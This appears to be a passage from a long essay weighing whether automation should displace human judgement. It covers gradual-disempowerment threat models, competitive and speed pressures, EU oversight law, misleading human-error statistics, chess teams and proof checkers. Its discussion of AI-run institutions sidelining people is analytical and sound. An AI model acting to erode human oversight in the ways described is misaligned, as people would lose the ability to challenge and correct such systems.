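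Early readers had similar doubts. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, the scholar Walter Ong told a conference that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", and Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that the notion of technique was too broad. Piel's objection is more damaging because, if every efficient method counts as technique, then a well-organised campaign against technique is also technique, and no evidence could count against the theory.

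### Institutions that stop depending on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) combine the historical and competitive arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

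The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work, including decisions.
2. Firms and states that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.
3. People expect machines to take over their skills and stop investing in them, which makes replacement likelier still.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.

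The paper's historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a state can ignore most of its citizens and buy the loyalty of its elites and army. Ordinary remedies may also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. All of this could happen without a conspiracy or a power-seeking AI system.

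Weber had already rejected part of this reasoning. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable to slave economies but had no power, so being needed is not enough to give people power. It may still be necessary, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that. But if people gained influence from their usefulness through law, ownership and organisation, these might preserve some of that influence for a while after people are no longer useful.

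*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the most detailed reply, which is based on ownership. Wages may disappear, but people will still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Few people own much capital, so an extreme concentration of power is more likely. On this view, it is unclear why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers were warning them. The notes offer a guess that, if AI systems reliably do what people intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes also argue that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose out,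 but even on this account most people's judgement could become marginal.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues give no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. It expects checks and balances to last, since American and Chinese systems, for example, are unlikely to cooperate much. But in their account, rivalry causes displacement without any collusion, so keeping the systems separate would not prevent it.

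The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario speeds up displacement. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ so much. People have organised against machines before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. These examples show that people contest displacement, but not that they can stop it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

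Part of the disagreement is about what people would have to lose to count as displaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test, which is whether people can still challenge decisions, change the objectives and revise the arrangements. By that test, a city that automates its entire water supply has lost nothing important as long as its council can still change how the system works.

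### The speed argument

Competition can also push people out even when the quality of their work hasn't fallen. Suppose a process takes ten hours, including one hour of review by a person, and engineers make everything except the review 100 times faster. The other nine hours shrink to 0.09, so the process now takes 1.09 hours and the review accounts for 92% of it.

| Speed of the machine steps | Total time | Person's share |
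|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 92% |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 99% |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. While the review takes an hour, the process can never be more than ten times faster than it was at the start, however fast the machines become. Removing the review would now cut the total from about 65 minutes to about five, whereas at the start it would have saved only a tenth of the time.

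This puts numbers to Cheek's complaint about human delay, and the arithmetic is right, but it covers only the time each case takes, not how many cases an organisation can handle. A hundred reviewers can work on a hundred cases at once. The effect of a delay also depends on the work, since an hour's wait could ruin a share trader but hardly matters to a mortgage applicant. An organisation can also keep human review but apply it to fewer cases. If a person checks one case in ten, the average time falls to 0.19 hours, though most cases then receive no human judgement.

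### What the competitive version needs

A slow organisation has to speed up only if being slow threatens it. More generally, for competition to make displacement inevitable, four conditions must hold:

1. Performance is measurable.
2. An organisation's survival depends on the measure.
3. Nobody can opt out.
4. The measure covers what matters.

The difficulty of measuring performance is less of an obstacle to displacement than it seems. A manager needs a score for each to compare a clerk with a program, but competition can bankrupt a firm that never learns why its rivals were cheaper. Profit is a weak measure, however, because it arrives late and reflects many things at once. A bank that dismisses its loan officers saves their salaries immediately, but may take years to discover that they had been spotting bad loans that the scoring model misses.

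Survival often depends only loosely on the measure. AT&T, the American telephone company, had little competition for most of the twentieth century. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the company took so long to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The operators' work was tied to so many other parts of the business that the company had to change those too, and even then automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Machines did eventually replace the operators, so weak competition and interdependent tasks delayed displacement but didn't prevent it.

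Displacement that starts slowly can later become sudden. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), improving AI can displace people in two ways. Firms may gradually reduce their human share, or firms run by people may carry on until AI production becomes cheaper and AI firms replace them all at once. An economy can shift from the gradual pattern to the sudden one as AI systems get better at coordinating with each other.

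Whether the measure covers a harm depends on who bears it. Competition will penalise a firm for removing people if doing so eventually hurts the firm, for example by driving away customers, though perhaps too late to be useful. It won't correct harm to outsiders. The previous section's results on incomplete objectives apply here, with the added problem that a firm that corrects its objective may lose business to one that doesn't.

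A public agency doesn't face bankruptcy, so correction of its mistakes has to come from politics. Australia's "robodebt" scheme removed the human checks on suspected welfare overpayments and used people's average income in place of their actual earnings in each period. The government scrapped it in 2020 and promised to refund AU$721 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

Opting out is sometimes easy, because customers may pay extra for a human service. But borrowers can't opt out of a credit score that every lender uses.

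### When people are worth keeping

Even if all four conditions hold, competition favours whatever arrangement scores best, and that arrangement may include people. Economists have worked out when it is likely to.

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. They separate prediction from judgement, which means working out what each outcome would be worth. They find that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less.

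Suppose a bank is deciding whether to block a card payment. Blocking a fraudulent payment saves $100. Blocking a genuine one costs $450 if it leaves a customer stranded abroad and $50 otherwise. The two costs are equally likely, and only a person can tell which applies.

- If the bank knows only that 1% of payments are fraudulent, it should allow them all. The person's knowledge changes nothing.
- If a program can pick out payments with a 50% chance of fraud, blocking one saves $50 on average and costs either $25 or $225. Without the person, the bank should still allow these payments. With the person, it can block the cheap half and gain $25 on each, or $12.50 per flagged payment.
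- If the program is always right, the bank never blocks a genuine payment, and the person's knowledge is worthless again.

The value of the person's judgement rises and then falls. It also disappears if a program learns to identify which customers are stranded.

The second model, from *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), concerns jobs made up of several tasks. It assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

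For example, suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks and achieves a quality of 0.5 on each. The product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that achieves 0.4 on one task is worse at it than the worker, but using it lets the worker spend all day on the other task. If that raises the other task's quality to 1, the product's quality rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The next table shows what happens when a second, equally good machine becomes available for the worker's remaining task.

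| Quality of each machine | Worker and one machine | Two machines | Worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Until the second machine exists, the product depends entirely on the worker, and each improvement in the first machine makes the worker's task more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise when firms automate only part of a job, and that forecasts that add up the separate risks to each task will overstate displacement. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even if the machines improve smoothly.

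This changes the conclusion of the speed argument. A person who takes up 92% of the time is a bottleneck, but may be either the next part of the process to remove or the most valuable one, depending mostly on whether a good enough machine exists for that task. Both models explain why partial automation can make people more important, but neither gives a reason to expect automation to stop there.

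### Machine tools and managers' choices

People's decisions about what to build partly determine which machines exist. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), described two ways of automating metal-cutting tools after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, an engineer in an office wrote the instructions from a drawing, and the machinist was supposed only to load and watch the machine.

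Noble argued that numerical control did not win on efficiency alone. The US Air Force paid for much of its development and created a market for it, and managers liked the prospect of moving control from the shop floor to the office. In practice, the machines still needed skilled operators to step in when something went wrong.

The case is an imperfect test because numerical control could cut complex curved aircraft parts that a machinist could not easily trace by hand. That advantage mattered much less for simpler parts. Noble's history is therefore good evidence against the idea that engineers always find and adopt the one best method, but weaker evidence that record-playback would have survived in an open market. Both methods automated the repetitive work, so the choice between them was mainly about whose judgement the machine would follow.

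### Law as a way of opting out

Governments can make choices of this kind for a whole market. If every firm has to keep a person, no firm gains an advantage by removing one. The European Union has two relevant provisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", the article doesn't cover a decision in which someone has played a real part. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a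 credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, credit checks and the administration of justice. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that firms using these systems must make sure the overseers are competent.

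These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

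Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said the delay would allow time to finish the technical standards and denied that it meant backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which also mentions reports of lobbying by technology firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, noted that supporters of the delay spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Competition evidently puts pressure on lawmakers as well as firms. So far this pressure has postponed the requirement without removing it, and the new dates are fixed.

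Neither provision guarantees that people will make most decisions. Article 22 can amount to an appeal after the decision, and Article 14 requires only that someone can step in. Experiments can test whether such overseers catch many errors.

Firms can also opt out voluntarily by counting costs that they usually ignore. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, who work at the Santander bank's AI lab, propose that a firm put each role through five checks before automating it. All but the first produce a risk score from 0 to 1:

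1. If automation brings a net benefit of less than 15%, keep the person.
2. If the loss of unwritten expertise scores 0.70 or more, keep the person.
3. If the loss of resilience scores 0.70 or more, keep the person.
4. If the regulatory risk scores 0.70 or more, let the AI act under human supervision.
5. If the loss of trust scores 0.70 or more, let the AI assist while a person decides.

A role that passes all five still needs supervision if its weighted average risk is 0.60 or more. Otherwise the firm automates it.

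The scheme shows that a firm can optimise and still keep people if it measures enough. But the researchers set the scheme's weights by consensus within the lab and tried it on stylised roles, so nobody yet knows whether firms that use it do better. A firm that uses it could also lose to a less careful rival before any of the risks materialise.

Even here, much of the case for keeping people is legal. In one example, a loan-approval role scores 0.61 for loss of resilience, which is low enough to pass. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory risk, so it keeps a human supervisor. The researchers assume that regulatory risk will rise by 0.05 a year as countries require more oversight, but the EU's delay makes this less certain. They also recommend a warning when machines do at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless regulation requires a human in the loop at any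 step. But the person required by law may not know how to run the process if the machines fail.

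## Accident statistics that blame human error

People who want to automate a task often cite accident statistics to argue that humans are the least reliable part of a system. The best-known one is that human error causes 94% of car crashes.

Between 2005 and 2007, researchers from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated crashes at the scene. They weighted a sample of 5,470 to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that they assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of these.

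### How the researchers coded a crash

For each crash the researchers recorded four main things:

1. what the vehicle was doing beforehand
2. the critical event, meaning the circumstance that led to the first impact
3. the critical reason, meaning the immediate reason for that event
4. associated factors, meaning anything else likely to have made a crash more probable

The 94% comes only from the third item. The researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash, often the last failure in the chain of events. Suppose a driver takes a wet bend too fast and slides off the road. A researcher could code this as a driver's decision error, even if better drainage or a warning sign would have prevented it.

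This method tends to assign the critical reason to the driver, because the driver is usually the last to act. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, but that figure is a poor measure of how much road design matters, because the road was designed long before the crash.

NHTSA broke down the crashes it assigned to drivers as follows:

| Type of error | Examples | Share |
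|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly | 41% |
| Decision | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance | Overcompensating, poor directional control | 11% |
| Non-performance | Mostly falling asleep | 7% |
| Other | | 8% |

Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons each accounted for about 2% of crashes. The figure for vehicles may well be too low, because the researchers mostly examined only the outside of the car. They could spot a bald tyre but would often have missed a fault in the engine or steering. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the 2% to state legislators as a reason to doubt that vehicle safety inspections make roads safer.

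The agency warned against this reading, writing that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault to the driver, the vehicle or the environment.

### How the figure spread

NHTSA's leaders ignored the warning. In January 2016 the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, said at the Washington Auto Show that a human mistake was the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes, and promoted autonomous vehicles at the same event, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). Two years later Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, said on television that 94% of accidents "occur because of human error". Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that Chao then used the figure to argue for autonomous vehicles. Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong* reports that NHTSA's website called the figure the "critical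 and tragic fact" behind autonomous vehicles' potential to save lives.

The survey covered any crash after which at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing, not only the "serious crashes" mentioned on the website or the "fatal" ones Rosekind mentioned. *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008) shows that police reported no injury, or only a possible one, in 52% of the weighted sample, and a death in about 2%.

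In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, called on the department to stop using the statistic. She told the Associated Press it was dangerous because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed it within days. In an interview for Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she said the automated-vehicle industry had used the figure to claim that its cars would simply fix the problem. She accepted that drivers bear some responsibility but did not offer a better percentage.

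### Aviation and the accidents that don't happen

The usual estimate is that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) write that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify plans for aircraft with far less human involvement. One of their examples is Uber's plan for air taxis. Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

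Holbrook and colleagues don't dispute the 80% figure, but they object that nobody has a matching one for the accidents people prevent. Crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights, and usually do so without difficulty. Airlines and regulators rarely record these successes. NASA's incident-reporting system receives nearly 2,000 reports a week, but such systems collect reports of things that went wrong. Pilots and air traffic controllers told the researchers that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, not as something to report.

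The report compares this to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, Allied planners wanted to put extra armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so those were the places to protect. In both cases a flight's outcome determines whether it gets into the data, but the planners saw only aircraft that had survived, while aviation safety analysts see mostly flights that failed.

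Holbrook and colleagues looked for successes in ordinary flight records. On one flight, the crew changed the selected speed early and so avoided going too fast at 1,000 feet. An accident database would never include that flight.

Removing the crew could also be a mistake that takes years to show up. Fatal accidents are so rare that, by one estimate the report cites, a safety measure's effect may take up to six years to appear in the statistics, and by then airlines will have changed thousands of other things.

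This is a good argument that the evidence for removing pilots is incomplete. It leaves open whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause, since the missing data could in principle show either. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that engineers who understood what crews do well could design machines to do it too.

### 157,000 interventions

Members of NASA's team later put a number on the imbalance in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association. They calculated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. The working appears to be:

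1. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident.
2. If crews handle a malfunction on 20% of flights, they intervene 629,000 × 0.2 = 125,800 times per accident.
3. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, they intervene 125,800 ÷ 0.8 = 157,250 times per human-error accident.

The result is large mainly because accidents are rare. Even if human error contributed to every accident, there would still be 125,800 interventions for each one.

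But not every intervention prevents an accident. A crew that switches off a faulty sensor has intervened, even if the aircraft would have landed safely anyway. If every malfunction would otherwise have ended in an accident, one flight in five would crash without its crew. Estimating how many accidents crews prevent requires knowing how many of the malfunctions would have become accidents if nobody had responded. No one has measured this, but the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

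| Malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented per human-error accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,250 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

This calculation applies to aviation the earlier condition that a person must repair more failures than they cause. Crews meet this condition if more than about 1 in 157,000 malfunctions would have led to an accident without them, which seems very likely in aircraft that rely on a crew to handle malfunctions. However, the calculation compares pilots with an empty cockpit. The relevant comparison is with the machine that would replace them, which could handle many of the same malfunctions. ALPA also has an interest in the number, because it campaigns against airlines flying with fewer pilots.

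The 80% figure may also be unfair to pilots. If an engine fails and the crew responds badly, investigators may list human error as a factor, although the crew didn't cause the engine failure. Removing the crew would not have saved the flight either. So some of the accidents attributed to human error are probably equipment failures that the crew failed to recover from.

### The weakest link in computer security

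Security specialists often call people the weakest link. *In Defence of the Human Factor* (Mc Mahon, 2020) traces the phrase's popularity in the field to two books, one by Bruce Schneier in 2000 and one by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon in 2002. Schneier argued that even a flawless computer would be insecure, because it would eventually have to interact with a user.

The usual statistic comes from the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches and finds a "human element" in 62% of them. The share was 60% a year earlier, a difference Verizon considers too small to deserve much analysis.

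A breach falls into this category if someone contributed to it unintentionally. In the 2025 edition, according to DomainTools, the components were:

- abuse of credentials such as passwords, 32%
- social actions such as phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a deceptive message, 23%
- errors, 14%
- interaction with malicious software, 7%

The components add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of them. The largest component is the hardest to blame on one person. An employee may have typed a password into a fake website, but the employer may also have failed to require a second proof of identity.

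The percentage of data breaches attributed to people depends on the definition. Until 2024, Verizon's figure included thefts by employees. Its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* excluded them because the company wanted to show how many breaches security training might prevent, and training is unlikely to stop deliberate theft. The change reduced the share from 76% to 68%.

Which breaches reach the database matters just as much. The share involving insiders, whether careless or malicious, rose from 20% to 35% in the 2024 edition, partly because new contributors supplied breaches that organisations had been legally required to disclose. Many were mundane mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person. The insiders' share was 12% in the 2026 edition, for which Verizon had gathered more data on ransomware and extortion campaigns. Changes in employees' behaviour are unlikely to explain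 swings this large.

Software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with one, compared with 16% for phishing. People write the flawed code, and other people are slow to fix it. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identified as known to be exploited by attackers. But Verizon counts such breaches under a separate measure of third-party involvement, which reached 48%. A breach can count towards both measures, so the 62% attributed to people doesn't mean that technology was to blame for only 38%.

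Mc Mahon argues that people who talk about the "weakest link" mean the users of technology and never its engineers. Mc Mahon cites the roughly 20 security updates Apple released for its latest iPhone software in 2019 as evidence that the other links are weak too, and asks whether anyone would blame drivers if cars needed repairs every fortnight. This is a fair challenge to the slogan, but a count of updates doesn't show which link is weakest. That would require measuring all the links on the same scale.

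### Can training strengthen the link?

If careless employees are the problem, training them should help. Researchers can test this by sending staff simulated phishing emails and recording who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health in which more than 19,500 employees were sent ten phishing campaigns over eight months. It concludes that training was of "limited value". According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course were about as likely to be fooled as those who had taken it long before. *Phishing Training Falls Short* (Witts) reports that training reduced failures by 1.7% overall.

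Interactive lessons looked better. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, people who completed one were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but very few did. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

SC Media UK's *Research* also reports that 56% of the employees in the trial clicked at least one malicious link. This can happen without widespread carelessness, because someone who resists 92% of phishing emails still has about a 57% chance of clicking at least one of ten. If 100 such people each receive a single email, at least one of them will almost certainly click. A company whose security depends on nobody clicking should therefore expect it to fail even with fairly careful staff.

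Some phishing training may make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) showed half of the participants a training page when they fell for a simulated email, and showed the other half nothing. In the trained half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined this further in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. After adjusting for past behaviour and lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The lasting differences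 accounted for most repeat clicking.

Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so this study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of clicking. The page's design seemed to matter, though, as pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how attackers exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, largely eliminated the increase. Employees who engaged with the page were more likely to repeat the mistake than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a click without consequences may have emboldened them.

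KnowBe4, which sells security training, claims a much better result. The share of employees who fall for simulated attacks drops by 86%, from 33.1%, after a year of its training, according to *Research Finds Training Can Produce Huge Reductions in Phishing Success* (2025). A fall over time is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly chosen groups, because later emails may be easier to spot and staff may learn to recognise the tests. The two randomised studies are more convincing, and they suggest that ordinary training changes little.

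This supports Brandwine's view that asking people to pay attention is a poor safeguard, but it doesn't follow that people add nothing. Verizon found that in simulations during 2023, 20% of users reported the phishing email, as did 11% of those who had clicked on it. One early report can let a security team delete the message from everybody else's inbox. If that stops the attack, Verizon's breach percentages can't include it, because there was no breach.

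### Missing denominators, hindsight and the last person

All these figures are shares of failures. Judging how reliable people are also requires knowing how many times they could have failed. The human share can rise even when people perform exactly as before. If equipment and people each cause 50 accidents a year, and engineers then eliminate 90% of the accidents caused by equipment, the human share rises from 50% to about 91%.

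| | Equipment | People | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After | 5 | 50 | 91% |

A high share of accidents attributed to human error may therefore be a sign of good engineering. The share also can't predict how automation will affect the accident rate, because a fleet of driverless cars would have no driver errors even if it crashed twice as often as cars with drivers.

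The same person can also seem reliable or unreliable depending on the denominator. Mc Mahon points out that an office worker probably clicks on hundreds of links a day. At 200 a day for 230 working days, one bad click a year is an error rate of 1 in 46,000, far lower than the nominal rates that reliability analysts give skilled workers. But the employees in Hydari and colleagues' study clicked on 12% of the simulated phishing emails. The rate per phishing email is better for comparing people with an email filter, provided the comparison also counts the genuine messages each rejects.

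Hindsight inflates the human share further. Tri-Level, an older crash study, is another common source for the claim that human error causes most crashes. Shinar, one of the study's researchers, said that people often cite it for the wrong reason, according to Visual Expert. Shinar explained that it counted behaviour that, "had it been different", would have prevented the accident. Almost every crash meets that test, because somebody could nearly always have slowed down or set off later. Many would also meet an equivalent test for the car or the road. An investigator also knows the outcome, whereas a driver who pulls into a gap in traffic may be doing what worked the day before.

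Investigators also have to stop somewhere, and the last person involved is a convenient place. Mc Mahon borrows the idea of "acceptable accident causes" from the safety researchers Hollnagel and Amalberti, who observed that investigators tend to settle on causes that an organisation can correct within accepted limits of cost and time. Dismissing an employee is much cheaper than rebuilding a computer network. But looking further back still leaves people in the explanation. Some road safety advocates blame people for 100% of crashes, because people design the roads and write the laws, while others say 0%, because the faults are systemic. The 100% figure doesn't help anyone decide whether to automate, since people design automated systems too.

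### What the figures do establish

The road figures do show where a safety device could help. NHTSA assigned about 845,000 of its 2.2 million crashes to recognition errors, so a device that made up for every lapse of attention, and caused no new crashes, could prevent up to 39% of the total. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. It is still a good reason to install automatic emergency braking, Cheek's model case, and also a reason to build roads on which a moment's inattention does less harm.

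The phishing studies show that ordinary, fairly careful people make mistakes at a rate that training barely changes. A system in which one such mistake causes a disaster is badly designed. The best remedy may be automation, a second check, or a limit on what a stolen password can give access to.

None of these figures shows that people are the least reliable part of a system, or that replacing them would reduce errors. Showing either would require failure rates for both people and machines under similar conditions. Such figures are starting to appear for cars. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. But researchers have not agreed on how to make the comparison fair, partly because driverless cars operate only in limited areas, according to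 the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*.

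## Contests between people and machines on the same task

In a contest, people and machines attempt the same task and are scored by the same rule, which allows a comparison that accident records do not. Machines have done well in these contests for decades, most clearly in games and proofs, which are formal systems in the strict sense.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but the assisted match ended 3–3. Kasparov explains in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that neither player had to worry about tactical blunders, so his advantage in calculation no longer mattered.

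In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, which anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. According to Kasparov, the mixed teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were skilled at getting the computers to analyse the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good procedure could beat both a strong computer alone and a stronger player with a computer but a worse procedure.

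For several years, some of the best evidence for keeping a person involved came from chess, a strictly formal system. In a 2014 article for *Wired*, Kevin Kelly reported that mixed teams of people and engines had won 53 games in that year's freestyle championship, while engines alone had won 42. These totals depend on how many of each kind entered, and some teams may have had faster hardware or better-prepared openings.

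Chess engines have improved enormously since then. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional engines. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to it in 2020.

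The best remaining test of whether people can improve on a chess engine's play is correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move and the international federation lets them use engines. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. If human guidance still added much, the people best at it should win regularly. It might still add a little without changing the results, since chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough.

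A watcher is useful only if they repair more failures than they cause, which explains why the partner's value disappeared. Suppose an engine chooses a losing move once in 10,000 moves, and its partner spots half of these mistakes. The partner does more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than one good move in 20,000. Nobody could have met that standard in 2005 either, but engines then made far more mistakes for people to catch.

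### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof is also, in principle, a series of legal steps, but mathematicians leave out whatever they think a competent colleague can fill in. A journal's referees judge whether the gaps are harmless.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, described how human checking of a proof can fail in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about structures called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson released an argument that the theorem could not be true. Simpson had not found the faulty step in the proof, so the mistake could have been in his argument instead. The theorem was in fact false, but Voevodsky kept believing his proof until the autumn of 2013. The referees had missed the error, and so had Voevodsky and Kapranov when they considered a similar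 objection themselves.

Another of Voevodsky's papers, from 1993, relied on a false lemma. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, checked every step. Voevodsky repaired the argument with a weaker lemma. He thought readers rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. Errors also get past Brandwine's approvers, but they stop paying attention because they are tired of approving, not because they trust someone as Voevodsky's readers did.

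A proof checker takes over the step-by-step checking of a proof. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the software expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows from the rules. It applies the same test to every step, regardless of the proof's length or the author's reputation. A bug in the kernel could let an error through, but the kernel is small enough that other programmers can write independent versions and compare the results.

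In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began producing proofs faster than referees could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), one model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' computing for each solution it found. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Another gives a way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37.

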